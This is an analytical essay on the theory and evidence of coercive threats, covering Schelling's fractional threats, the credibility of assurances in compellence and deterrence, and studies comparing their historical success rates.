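Schelling acknowledged assuming that P stays the same whatever π is. He compared this to a population with two sorts of burglar, those who steal for money, whom a high enough risk of prison is certain to deter, and those who steal for fun, whom no risk deters. If burglars differ more gradually in how much they fear prison, each reduction in π will tempt a few more of them. The threatener then has to weigh the extra burglaries against the benefit of punishing a smaller share of burglars, and the best π may be well above the minimum.

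He also noted that a smaller punishment can serve the same purpose as a less likely one. In the example, a threatener that could inflict a fifth of the harm on both sides would not need to randomise. Randomising is useful when no smaller punishment is available, as when someone wants to threaten tear gas but has only a grenade. Scaling down a threat limits the damage if it fails. Randomising can scale down a promise too. Someone whose only available reward is too generous can offer a lottery ticket for it, which saves money when the promise succeeds.

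A fractional threat may help only a little. In a model by Slantchev, a state decides whether to resist a challenger that may be weak or tough. A tough challenger will attack in any case. A weak one will back down only if resistance carries at least an 80% risk of war. If resistance means that an attack would certainly lead to war, the state will resist as long as the challenger has less than an 80% chance of being tough. If the state can reduce the risk of war to just over 80%, it will resist until the chance that the challenger is tough reaches about 83%. A fractional threat helps much more in Schelling's example because a risk of just over 20% is enough to stop the target.

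### Who rolls the dice?

A threatener cannot make a fractional threat by saying that it might punish. Schelling pointed out that a threatener who says this admits it will still be free to choose, and the target will expect it not to punish because punishing would hurt the threatener too. Something outside the threatener's control has to determine whether the punishment happens.

Slantchev illustrates this with a modified game of chess. If one player has a queen across the middle of the board while the other has a knight across it, both suffer a disaster worse than losing. Whoever crosses first is safe, because the other player would cause the disaster by crossing too. Now suppose that a referee rolls a die after each move made in this position, and the disaster happens only on a six. The second player may now cross as well, because players who would never choose the disaster may still accept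 a one-in-six chance of it. The two then share the risk until one gives way.

Schelling thought limited war could take the place of the die. A small war can grow into a large one through accident, panic or misunderstanding, and neither side can entirely remove that danger. A government can therefore threaten to fight a limited war even when nobody would believe it would deliberately start a general one. If the threat fails and the limited war carries a one in twenty chance of general war, the odds are still nineteen to one that both sides will escape it.

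A threat of this sort can also remain credible after it is defied. A state that takes a one-in-twenty risk of general war and avoids it has learned little about the next crisis, just as someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has not learned that the game is safe. But if ten crises each carry a separate one-in-twenty chance of general war, the chance that at least one leads to general war is about 40%.

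### Punishment by accident

The cost formula also assumes that a target who complies will escape punishment, but a gun pointed at a burglar may go off while he is putting his hands up. Schelling imagines a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun on him. The driver accelerates and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. He cannot make this threat convincing without starting to carry it out, and either of them may die in a crash before the hitchhiker understands and complies.

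Schelling modeled this by supposing that the probability of accidental punishment is proportional to π, so it can be written as aπ. A watchdog that is more likely to bite burglars, for example, is also more likely to bite the postman. If the target is otherwise certain to comply, the threat is worth (1 − aπ) − aπY, which is positive only if π is below 1/(a(1 + Y)). But the threat works only if π is above 1/(1 + X), so there may be no value of π that meets both conditions.

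With X = 4 and Y = 9 as before, suppose that a is 0.25, so a threat that is certain to punish defiance also has a one-in-four chance of punishing compliance. The threatener must keep π between 0.2 and 0.4. A threat with π = 1 is worth −1.5, while one with π just above 0.2 is worth about 0.5. If a is 0.5 or more, no threat is worth making, even if the target would reliably obey it.

The risks of accident and defiance can together remove nearly all of the threatener's gain, even when either risk alone would leave a comfortable one. If P is 0.2 and a is 0.25, the target complies in four cases out of five, and in those cases the threat is worth about 0.5. In the fifth case, the expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.8, or about 0.04.

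### Costs that remain when the threat works

Many threats need equipment. In his book on military threats, Slantchev begins his account of their characteristics with the point that military moves are inherently costly. A state that mobilises an army to support a demand must pay for it even if the other side gives in at once.

If preparation costs k, the average value of a threat falls to qG − (1 − q)c − k, and the threat is cheaper than a promise only if q is greater than (c + k)/(b + c). If the landlord must spend $2,000 preparing a convincing lawsuit before he files anything, the break-even point rises from two-thirds to 10/12, or about 83%. If preparation costs as much as the reward, the threat is never cheaper, even if it is certain to work. But a threatener who can use the same equipment against many targets can spread the cost across them, which makes the multiplication effect more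 valuable.

Equipment costs can also affect the size of the threat. Schelling noted that someone who has to display the weapon should choose tear gas over grenades if it is frightening enough and costs less. If grenades are cheaper, the threatener has a reason to threaten more harm than necessary.

A threatener must also find out whether the target has complied. Baldwin argued that this usually costs more with threats than with promises. A target that can escape punishment by hiding its behaviour has no reason to obey, whereas one that expects a reward has a reason to provide evidence of compliance. He thought promises still require monitoring, because the target may forge the evidence or not bother to collect it.

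Threats can also damage the relationship. Baldwin suggested that threats tend to produce fear and resistance, and that people may resist the threat itself as well as the demand. He distinguished a "spill-over effect" on other current dealings from a "scar effect" on future ones. The tenant who leaves under threat may refuse to let the landlord show the flat to buyers, and may warn other people not to rent from him. If the landlord expects this to cost him $1,500, he should subtract that from the $10,000 he hopes to gain, even if he never goes to court.

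Promises also have drawbacks that are easy to miss. Baldwin observed that someone known for buying off troublemakers gives others a reason to make trouble. Paying can also look weak. He wrote that when North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo*, it was unthinkable that President Johnson would offer to buy it back.

A threatener does not bear the target's cost of complying. If the criminal demands something that costs the painting's owner $90 and benefits him by only $10, he still gains from threatening her, although together they are $80 worse off. To get the same thing with a promise, he would have to pay her at least $90, so he would not make the offer. This is why De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2009), in *Carrots versus sticks*, regard threats as more dangerous when the threatener does not care about the target's welfare. They also argue that threats lose some of their advantage when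 the threatener knows little about the targets or the targets differ widely. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, add that a system of punishments impoverishes the people from whom it demands most. For example, if a law threatened landowners with fines for failing to protect rare birds, those with the most birds on their land would bear the highest costs.

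Targets may also spend money to protect themselves. Schelling gave many examples of people who make themselves harder to threaten. Banks fit time locks to their vaults, so that a robber gains nothing by threatening the manager. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. Police officers used numbered tickets that they could not erase, so an officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could no longer give in to a threat. A person can also share the expected loss through insurance, or become unreachable, since a racketeer cannot sell protection to someone he can never find at home.

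These precautions cost the target something even if nobody makes a threat. They save the threatener from a costly failure only if he learns of them before committing himself. A robber who knows about the time lock will probably stay away, but one who discovers it after threatening to shoot the manager has made a demand she cannot meet.

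## Why does a compellent threat need a credible promise?

A family that expects a kidnapper to kill his hostage either way has no reason to pay, even if it believes his threat. Every threat therefore needs an assurance, a promise to spare the target if it complies. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that he had trouble with this at home. When he hinted that bad behaviour would make him angry, one child would begin to take notice, until another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already". He also noted that governments offer amnesty to rebels who surrender, and that libraries offer forgiveness when they campaign to get their books back.

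The target of a threat may doubt the assurance that it will be spared if it complies, because compliance can change what the threatener prefers. By definition, the threatener starts out preferring not to carry out the punishment. But a kidnapper who has collected the ransom still has a hostage who can describe him to the police, and he may now prefer to kill her. A state that has made its neighbour give up a fortress will find the neighbour easier to invade.

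### A threat that fails on its own

Schelling captured the problem in another small game between Row and Column. Column again moves first, and each cell gives Row's payoff first.

| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
|---|---|---|
| Row answers i | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Row answers ii | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Row wants Column to pick II. Without a commitment, Row will answer I with i, which gives it 2 instead of 1, and II with ii, which gives it 5 instead of 4. Column would then get nothing from II, so it picks I. Row can threaten to answer I with ii, promise to answer II with i, or do both.

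| Row commits itself to | Column gets from I | Column gets from II | Column picks | Row gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | I | 2 |
| The threat only | 1 | 0 | I | 1 |
| The promise only | 5 | 4 | I | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 4 | II | 4 |

The threat alone leaves Row worse off than saying nothing, because Column still picks I and Row then has to carry out the threat. The promise alone changes nothing. Combining them works, although Row must give up the 5 it could get by exploiting Column's compliance. Row needs a way to bind itself to the promise, such as a fine of more than 1 for breaking it. Column is in the same position as the spies who were promised immunity.

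Column knows Row's payoffs in this game, but a real target seldom knows the payoffs of the side threatening it. In *Modeling threats and promises*, Zagare and Kilgour study threats combined with promises when the two sides are unsure of each other's preferences, and apply their model to the Munich crisis of 1938. They find that an equilibrium always exists in which neither side tries to overturn the status quo. All-out conflict and failed attempts to seize the prize are also possible, but only when the players lack information about preferences. Because the players may not reach the peaceful equilibrium, a threat paired with a promise is less dependable than Schelling's table suggests.

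### How much doubt can a threat survive?

A simple condition shows how the two kinds of credibility combine. Suppose that the punishment would cost the target L and that meeting the demand would cost it D. The target expects punishment with probability p if it refuses and with probability s if it complies. Refusing then costs pL on average, and complying costs D + sL. The target complies if

D < (p − s)L.

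In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, Myerson (2018) likewise argues that the value of a deterrent threat is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities.

Suppose the target loses 100 (L) if punished and 30 (D) from meeting the demand itself. If the probability of punishment is 0.6 after refusal (p) and 0.1 after compliance (s), the target expects to lose 60 by refusing and 40 by complying, so it complies. If p rises to 0.9 and s to 0.7, it expects to lose 90 by refusing and 100 by complying, so it refuses, even though the threat is much more credible. In Schelling's game, Column loses 1 from meeting the demand and 4 if punished, so p must exceed s by more than a quarter for Column to comply.

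If a threatener raises the chance of punishment for refusal (p) and the chance of punishment despite compliance (s) by the same amount, the target's incentive to comply doesn't change. Once punishment for refusal is certain, the threatener can strengthen that incentive only by giving a better assurance that compliance won't be punished, and larger demands require better assurances. If the loss from punishment (L) is 100 and p is 1, a target will comply with a demand for 30 as long as s is below 70%, but with a demand for 90 only if s is below 10%.

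Myerson uses this reasoning against leaders who try to frighten opponents by being unpredictable. He accepts that the time and place of a strike should be a surprise, and that it can help to look indifferent to losses in war. But an opponent who cannot tell which behaviour will provoke a strike has no reason to behave well. Schelling's fractional threat is consistent with this, because a low p can still work if s is low enough.

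A threatener can also break an assurance without punishing anyone, by making another demand, as the criminal with the $100 painting did. Suppose each concession leads to another demand of the same size with probability r. A target that always concedes should expect to give up D + rD + r²D + …, which adds up to D/(1 − r). If r is 0.6 and the first demand is for 30, the target should expect to give up 75 in total.

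Suppose that refusal carries a 60% chance of losing 100, and that the threatener never punishes a target that has paid. A single demand for 30 would succeed, because 30 is less than the expected loss of 60 from refusing. But if the target thinks that r, the probability of another such demand after each payment, is above 0.5, it will refuse the first demand, because it expects repeated payments to total more than 60. Paying now and refusing next time would also be worse than refusing now. If r is 0.6, for example, the target would pay 30 and face a 60% chance of a second demand, which it would refuse at an expected loss of 60, for a total expected loss of 66.

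### Why deterrence has an easier time

A deterrent threat usually comes with evidence that complying is safe. If a state says it will shoot anyone who crosses its border, and its neighbour stays back for years without anyone firing, the neighbour has more reason each day to believe that staying back is safe. A state that wants its neighbour to withdraw a mile has no such evidence. It must convince the neighbour beforehand that it won't then demand a second mile, and Schelling thought that perhaps only a long record of keeping its word could do this.

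It may also be unclear how much compliance is enough. A minefield along a border shows the target which line it must not cross, but an advancing army does not show how far the target must retreat. Schelling warned that a compellent campaign, once under way, also tempts the threatener to reconsider its aims. An assurance that was sincere at the start may therefore be false by the end.

Blackmail shows the difference. A blackmailer who sells a set of compromising photographs for $1,000 can hand over the prints, but he cannot show that he has kept no copies. If the victim thinks he has, she must expect another demand. Suppose he instead uses the photographs to stop her from reporting one of his crimes. She knows he will keep copies, but this doesn't undermine the arrangement, because he needs them to keep deterring her. Each month that she stays silent and he publishes nothing makes his assurance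 that he won't publish them more believable.

A kidnapper has to promise to give up the hostage he is threatening to harm. Schelling considers a robber whose rich victim has no money on him. The robber can take a hostage while he waits for payment, but he must find a convincing way to commit himself to returning the hostage without exposing himself to identification or capture.

Deterrence can have this problem too. A deterrer's inaction confirms its promise not to attack, but only while it stays inactive. If the target believes it is about to be attacked anyway, it has more reason to strike first, which is what the deterrer wanted to prevent. In 1950, American forces in the Korean War crossed the parallel that had divided the two Koreas. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, cites the political scientist Thomas Christensen, who argues that the crossing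 convinced Mao of America's aggressive intent, so he dismissed later American promises of restraint. China then entered the war.

Myerson gives restraint as much weight as resolve, even when the aim is purely deterrent. A state that makes threats is asking its opponents to appease it, so it should hope they do not apply to it the common belief that appeasement encourages further demands. He adds that a promise can sometimes work without a threat. If an adversary plans to strike only in retaliation, to keep up its reputation for punishing aggression, a believable promise to stop provoking it may remove its motive.

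### The assurance dilemma

The political scientist Reid Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* that the steps a state takes to make its threats severe and believable tend to undermine its assurances. He calls this the assurance dilemma in the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. Some states intend to punish even if the target complies, but Pauly is more interested in how sincere states also undermine their assurances.

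A coercer can make its promise less credible by attaching several demands to the same punishment. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa was under pressure both to end apartheid and to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. According to Pauly, documents and testimony from its leaders show that they refused to sign because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. In the notation above, s was nearly as high as p, and harsher sanctions would have raised both.

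A coercer may also fail to control its partners. If an ally or a domestic faction wants more than the coercer does, and can inflict punishment on its own, the target gains little by satisfying only the coercer.

The third danger is that a concession may incriminate the target. Pauly writes that recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers show that in the 1990s Iraq tried never to reveal more about its weapons programmes than it thought its opponents already knew. A full confession might have given them new reasons to punish it. Saddam stopped making concessions once he decided that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions.

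This evidence is valuable because it comes from the targets' own deliberations, and a target's beliefs determine p and s. But Pauly's main cases (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran) all concern nuclear programmes, which most governments pursue in secret, so the fear of self-incrimination may be unusually strong in these cases. The remedies also tend to change more than one thing at once. For example, a coercer that stops demanding regime change makes its assurance more credible but also asks for less, and Pauly accepts that the size of the demand explains part of what he found.

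Pauly looks for the same pattern in ransomware. In May 2017, hackers linked to North Korea used the WannaCry program to encrypt the files on 230,000 computers, and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim to restore them. A week later only about 300 victims had paid, a success rate of just over 0.1%. Many doubted that paying would get their files back, and the hackers did in fact make little effort to restore them. Distrust probably doesn't explain every refusal, since some victims must have had backups or files they could do without. Pauly notes that victims are more likely to pay if the ransom is small, if they need the data at once, as hospitals do, or if they are insured.

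The American oil embargo against Japan in 1941, as Pauly describes it, resembles the case of repeated demands. In late August, Japan's ambassador offered concessions, some of them in language the Americans had asked for in April. On 3 September, President Roosevelt added two conditions. Japan conceded more, and the United States broke off the talks. It reopened them in November and added ten more demands on the 26th. By then, in Pauly's view, Japan's leaders had concluded that nothing they did would end the embargo, and they chose war.

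Pauly concedes that no theory of coercion can fully explain that decision, and he relies heavily on the political scientist Dale Copeland for his account of the talks. The sequence would also fit another explanation, that Washington had always wanted more than Japan would give and revealed this in stages. In that case, Japan would have faced one very large demand, and a better assurance might not have been enough.

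Pauly also distinguishes assurances from rewards. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and secretly offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The pledge was an assurance because it promised to withhold the threatened punishment, while the withdrawal was an additional benefit, and so a reward. Soviet archives indicate that Khrushchev was ready to accept the pledge without the withdrawal from Turkey. This supports Pauly's claim that the assurance mattered more than the reward, but it doesn't show that the assurance would have worked without the threat of invasion.

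### Does strength make restraint harder to promise?

A strong state can punish without much harm to itself, which makes its threats more believable. It can also easily make further demands after the target complies. Myerson concludes that weak states mainly have trouble convincing others of their resolve, while strong states mainly have trouble convincing others of their restraint. He thinks the most powerful state in the world therefore has the most to gain from a reputation for obeying international law on the use of force.

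Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that threats against much weaker states often fail because a target that gives in acquires a reputation for giving in. Suppose a threat would make the target accept any loss below 50. Meeting the demand would mean a loss of 30, but conceding would also make the target look weak and expose it to future demands worth another 25. The total is 55, so it refuses. A challenger who understood this could demand something worth less than 25 to the target, or give it slightly more than 5 in compensation. Sechser allows for both remedies but argues that military strength creates information problems that hinder them, because a strong challenger may not realise how much its target would lose by appearing weak.

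Cebul and colleagues agree that fear of future demands makes targets resist, but they doubt that targets do so to look tough. They think a simpler explanation is that the target expects intolerable demands whatever it does, so it may as well keep what it has for as long as it can. The challenger's best strategy depends on which explanation is right. In Sechser's version, a payment of just over 5 would settle the example above. But if the target expects the same punishment whether or not it complies (p equals s), the challenger would have to pay back more than the full 30, so it would do better to give the target some reason to believe in its restraint.

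In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues tested part of their theory on 1,028 Americans. Each read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for further concessions. The respondents then judged, as if they were policy advisers, how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand and if it complied.

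When China was the stronger side, respondents rated its threat about 0.4 points more credible on a five-point scale and its assurance about 0.2 points less credible. A record of restraint raised the assurance's credibility by about 0.3 points and had no detectable effect on the threat's credibility. Superior power and a record of restraint each made respondents less willing to resist, and the record reduced their willingness by about 13%.

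Power therefore weakened China's assurances, as the theory predicts, but helped China on balance. Cebul and colleagues suggest that power may not help on balance when a threat is already so credible that further strength can add little to it. Their typical respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat more credible. The target in the scenario was also the United States, whereas Sechser had in mind a weak state facing a much stronger one.

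The result for restraint also bears on Pauly's dilemma. If a threatener can improve its assurance without weakening its threat, the two do not always conflict. Cebul and colleagues make this point against Max Abrahms, a political scientist who studied terrorism and argued that the escalation that makes a threat believable also makes a promise of restraint hard to believe. The conflict seems real for some measures, such as a larger army or a more violent attack, but avoidable for others.

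### Ways to make an assurance credible

A threatener can cultivate a reputation for restraint, as China did in the more favourable version of the experiment, but a criminal who makes a single anonymous threat has no reputation to lose. Reputations also fade, and they may belong to a leader more than to a state. Bismarck annexed no Austrian territory after defeating Austria, and he worked to persuade Europe that Germany wanted nothing more, but his successors undid the effect. Myerson adds that voters tend to reward leaders for showing resolve and to see restraint as weakness. Because voters trust their own government, they overlook how little its adversaries trust it.

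A state with a bad reputation for keeping its promises can still make a credible one. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after receiving assurances that the United States would not seek regime change, and in 2011 the United States intervened militarily against that regime. Iran still accepted limits on its own programme in 2015. Pauly attributes this to other signals. The Obama administration had separated its nuclear demands from those about missiles and foreign policy, legislation had limited how far Congress could interfere with the lifting of sanctions, and Israel had decided not to attack for the time being.

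Pauly also recommends telling the target what the coercer already knows, so that the target can confess without revealing anything new. American and British officials did this with Libya, sharing intelligence they had gained by penetrating the network that had supplied its nuclear equipment. But the target also learns what it can continue to hide. A government like Saddam's, which admitted only what it thought others knew, could use such a briefing to decide how much to admit.

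The parties can also divide the exchange into instalments. A blackmailer with ten original letters might sell them one at a time for $100 each, so that neither side risks more than $100 at once. Schelling observed that dividing a transaction can create trust where there was none, because a side that cheats loses the remaining exchanges. Myerson similarly suggests that rival states begin with small reciprocal rewards. The method is weaker if both sides know which exchange will be the last, because nothing then deters cheating on it, and each side may then doubt the one before it. It also fails for things that cannot be divided, such as a hostage, or that can be copied, such as a photograph.

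A threatener may instead hand over something that it would lose by breaking its word. Schelling imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the last one left. He was sure that the United States would then never start a nuclear war against Russia, but less sure that the Russians could be certain of it. The side holding hostages can't see how much the other side values them. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he doesn't dislike her. Whoever holds the hostages can also use them to make compellent threats.

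Sometimes the target has to give the pledge. When compliance takes a long time, the target may stop complying if the threatener relieves the pressure at once. *The Art of Commitment* cites the British air force, which bombed the villages of Arab tribes to stop them raiding. The air force's terms included a fine and the surrender of hostages, partly so that it could enforce good behaviour later without bombing the villages again.

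Finally, a third party can guarantee the assurance. Schelling pointed out that a guarantor must be able to detect a broken promise and punish it. States have no court with reliable power over them, so Myerson looks to neutral countries, whose public criticism could damage a state's reputation. Allies can also help by making it known that they would condemn a partner that punished an adversary that had complied. These judgements help only if the adversary broadly shares them. Precise written terms would leave less to judgement, but Myerson warns that the other side may then find a way to meet them to the letter while doing equal harm.

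Blackmailers, like kidnappers, cannot use the courts to make their promises binding. Schelling noted that governments have long discouraged gambling and the illegal sale of liquor by refusing to enforce the contracts. The same refusal protects potential victims of blackmail. If a blackmailer could sign an enforceable agreement never to return, his victim would have more reason to pay him, and he would therefore have more reason to threaten her.

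## Does the record show that compelling is harder than deterring?

Schelling claimed that compelling is harder than deterring, and he supported the claim with examples rather than statistics. He thought compellent threats were harder to make credible because a deterrer can wait for the target to move, whereas someone trying to compel usually has to act first and set a deadline. The target of a compellent threat also has less evidence that complying is safe. If he was right, compellent threats should fail more often than deterrent ones. Published counts are consistent with this, since compellence succeeded in about 14% to 41% of cases, while two statistical studies of deterrence found success rates of 50% and 59%. But the researchers counted different things, and the way cases enter each count could produce a gap this large even if both kinds of threat worked equally well.

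For decades, few researchers collected data on compellence. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) reports that he searched political science journals from 1960 to 2006 and found 152 security articles with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title, and four with "compellence" or "compellent".

### Counting compellent threats

Sechser's dataset contains 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, one state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo in some material way, and threatened military force if it did not. He leaves out threats between states already at war, threats against rebels and other non-state groups, and vague demands that the target might have misunderstood. He also leaves out China's 1950 warning to American forces not to enter North Korea, because they had not yet crossed, although Washington had already decided to send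 them in.

Sechser's data exclude demands that a state accept the loss of something already seized from it. He treats these demands as deterrent because the target can comply by doing nothing. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed island and warning each other to drop their claims. Classifying such warnings as deterrent matches the convention adopted earlier for defining the status quo.

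Sechser codes compliance as full, partial or absent, and he separates what the target concedes from what the threatener takes by force. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, so he codes that threat as a failure, even though an American-led coalition then drove the Iraqi army out. Iran rejected American demands to release the embassy hostages in 1979 and let them go in 1981, but Sechser does not count the release as compliance because the threat had lapsed by then.

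Targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41.4%. That figure depends heavily on the definition of success. It counts partial compliance as failure, which lowers it, and includes targets that gave way only after some fighting, which raises it. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) later used the same dataset but counted only targets that gave way without the need for military force, and the rate fell to about 30%.

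Case studies give lower rates still. *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003), edited by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, examines American attempts since the Cold War to change a target's behaviour through threats or limited force. Its publisher, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), counts at least eight such attempts, against targets ranging from Somali warlords to North Korea. Art concluded that coercive diplomacy fails two times in three, according to Norton's (2004) review in the *Naval War College Review*. At a USIP briefing in June 2003, Art put the success rate at 20%.

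With about eight cases, reclassifying one changes the success rate by about 12 percentage points, and several are open to dispute. The book treats the 1994 negotiations over North Korea's nuclear programme as a failure. Robert Gallucci, who took part in them for the State Department, told the USIP briefing that they were a success, because the aim was to manage the immediate crisis and the threat of force had won some concessions. William Drennan, who wrote the book's chapter on Korea, argued that North Korea had successfully coerced the United States. Haiti is also hard to classify. According to Norton, its military ruler gave way in 1994 only after confirming that an invasion force was on its way, so one could call the outcome either a last-minute success for diplomacy or a very short war.

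Jakobsen's *Coercive Diplomacy* (2007) covers more cases, listing 37 Western attempts between 1990 and 2005 to stop military aggression, terrorism or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Only five, or 14%, brought lasting compliance without full-scale war. Of those five, only Haiti in 1994 and Libya's 2003 agreement to give up its weapons programmes were achieved without any use of force.

Jakobsen's tables also contain ten temporary successes, in which the target complied for a while and then stopped. Adding these gives 15 successes in 37 attempts, or 41%, the same as Sechser's rate. The match may be a coincidence, but the success rate depends heavily on how long compliance must last. It also depends on what counts as one case. Jakobsen divides the Bosnian war into seven rounds, with three failures, three temporary successes and one lasting success at the end. Someone who counted the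 whole war as one case could record a single success.

### Counting deterrent threats

Most statistical work on deterrence concerns cases that are both "extended" and "immediate". Deterrence is extended when a defender tries to protect another state, and immediate when a potential attacker has already made a threat and the defender has answered with one of its own (Signorino and Tarar, 2006, *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*). Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, tested the conditions for success on 58 such crises, of which he and Bruce Russett counted 34 (59%) as successes. Vesna Danilovic, whose work Sechser cites, found a 50% success rate for threats among great powers.

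Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed Huth and Russett's cases and accepted only ten as real instances of extended immediate deterrence, and at most two of those as successes. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, points out that the two pairs agreed on the definition but disagreed about what shows that a state seriously intends to attack or defend. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as official statements and troop movements. Lebow and Stein replied that governments move troops for many reasons, and they wanted other historical evidence of intent.

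The one clear deterrence success that Lebow and Stein found was an American threat that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964. Huth and Russett objected that even this case did not fit the definition, because the United States had threatened to suspend aid rather than to fight.

| Researchers | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser | 210 compellent threats, 1918–2001 | Full compliance | 41% |
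| Sechser and Fuhrmann | The same dataset | Compliance without the need for force | About 30% |
| Art | American attempts to compel since the Cold War | The policy objective | 20% to 33% |
| Jakobsen | 37 Western attempts to compel, 1990–2005 | Lasting compliance without full-scale war | 14% |
| Huth and Russett | 58 deterrence crises | The attacker holds back | 59% |
| Danilovic | Deterrent threats among great powers | The attacker holds back | 50% |
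| Lebow and Stein | 10 of Huth and Russett's crises | The attacker holds back | At most 20% |

The gap between Huth and Russett's 59% success rate for deterrence and Sechser's 41% for compellence is probably too wide to be due to chance in small samples. If every case were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty, although the cases are not fully independent, since several of Sechser's come from the disputes over German reparations in the 1920s. But depending on which crises are included, the deterrence rate varies by almost 40 points, more than twice the gap.

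Compromises also make success rates harder to compare. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which presents a dataset for 1895 to 1985, places compromises midway between success and failure. A researcher with only those two categories must count each compromise as one or the other. If researchers studying deterrence and those studying compellence choose differently, the success rates they report will differ for that reason alone.

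### How selection can create a gap

*Assumption #2* (Borghard 2021) notes that successful deterrence is hard to observe. If a ruler sees a well-defended border and decides not to cross it, there is no crisis to count. Some successful compellence is also hard to observe. A weak state may grant a powerful neighbour's polite request because it can guess what would follow a refusal, but Sechser's rules exclude demands backed only by an unspoken threat.

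Suppose that 100 rulers want to invade a neighbour, and that another 100 hold land that a neighbour wants back. In each group, 60 would give way to an explicit threat, so deterrence and compellence work equally well. Ten of the would-be invaders drop their plans before anyone threatens them, while 40 of the rulers holding land return it as soon as the neighbour asks.

| | Deterrence | Compellence |
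|---|---|---|
| Rulers | 100 | 100 |
| Would give way to a threat | 60 | 60 |
| Give way before anyone threatens | 10 | 40 |
| Receive a threat | 90 | 60 |
| Give way to the threat | 50 | 20 |
| Recorded success rate | 56% | 33% |

The record shows a gap of more than 20 points even though there is no real difference. If 40 would-be invaders had quietly stayed at home and only 10 landholders had agreed to a request, the gap would be just as wide in the other direction.

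Threateners also choose whom to threaten. Suppose the neighbours who want their land back can recognise 20 of the 40 rulers who will never give way, and leave them alone. They now threaten 40 rulers instead of 60 and still succeed with 20, so the recorded success rate for compellence rises from 33% to 50%, although no ruler has become easier to compel. A defender has less choice of cases, because the challenger decides when to start a crisis.

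Fearon shows that this can make a true relationship appear reversed. Imagine 100 rulers who are tempted to attack a state with a powerful ally, and 100 who are tempted to attack one with only a friendly neighbour. In the first group, nearly everyone expects the ally to fight, so only five start a crisis. Those five are so determined that four attack despite the ally's threat. In the second group, 40 start a crisis because they doubt that the neighbour will fight, and 20 of them back down when it threatens to. The ally's threats succeed in 20% of crises and the neighbour's in 50%, yet the state with the ally suffers four attacks and the other suffers 20.

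Huth and Russett found that, in their data, deterrence failed more often when the defender had a formal alliance with the state it was protecting. Signorino and Tarar found the same pattern with a model that correctly predicted more than 96% of the attackers' decisions. Their model starts once a crisis is under way, so it cannot be used to test whether selection into crises explains the pattern.

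Fearon uses the same reasoning to explain the low success rate that Lebow and Stein found. They dropped cases in which the threats were not very credible. Most of the remaining attackers had started a crisis even though they expected resistance, and such attackers are hard to stop.

The targets of compellence can be hard cases for a similar reason. Jakobsen observes that most governments that fear a military response never invade a neighbour or start a secret weapons programme. Compellence is therefore used on the governments that deterrence failed to stop, which are likely to believe that their vital interests are at stake.

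Some errors make deterrence look more successful than it is. If a state moves troops towards a border for an exercise and then withdraws them, a researcher may credit the defender's threat with stopping an attack that nobody had planned. Sechser thinks this problem affects compellence less, since a state is unlikely to demand something the target already plans to give up.

Other errors make compellence look worse. Governments sometimes issue demands they expect the target to reject. According to Norton, Art acknowledged that leaders may attempt coercive diplomacy to persuade voters they have tried everything before going to war. Sechser keeps such threats in his data because their insincerity is often clear only in hindsight, and removing them afterwards would remove failures. Keeping them is sensible for studying how targets respond, but it understates how often sincere demands succeed.

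Official language can also mislead anyone classifying cases as deterrence or compellence. In 2013, after Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had used chemical weapons, President Obama said that a military strike would deter him from using them. Borghard calls this coercion in disguise, because a state cannot deter something that has already happened. But a threat aimed only at preventing future chemical attacks can reasonably count as deterrence.

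In a 1986 study, Petersen collected both deterrent and compellent threats and found that the deterrent ones succeeded more often. Sechser doubts the comparison because Petersen treated every war between states as a failed compellent threat. For instance, Petersen counted Egypt and Syria as having made failed threats in 1973, when they attacked Israel by surprise without first demanding anything. Petersen also coded the Soviet Union as a compeller in the Cuban missile crisis, although it had made no demand and hoped to finish its missile sites before the Americans noticed.

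Sechser himself describes the evidence that compellence is harder as tentative, and that seems right. All the usable comparisons lean towards Schelling's claim, but none corrects for selection. The best evidence for the claim may be the many borders that nobody crosses, which no dataset of crises includes. However, some of those borders go uncrossed because the neighbouring state has no wish to cross them, and nobody knows how many.

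### Do stronger states compel more easily?

In Sechser's data, threats succeeded in 36% of cases when the threatening state had a larger military budget than its target and in 60% otherwise, even though military strength should make threats easier to believe. This fits his argument that giving in to a strong state invites more demands. Selection would also explain it, because a weak state has good reason to threaten only when it is confident of success, while a strong one can risk failure or ask for more.

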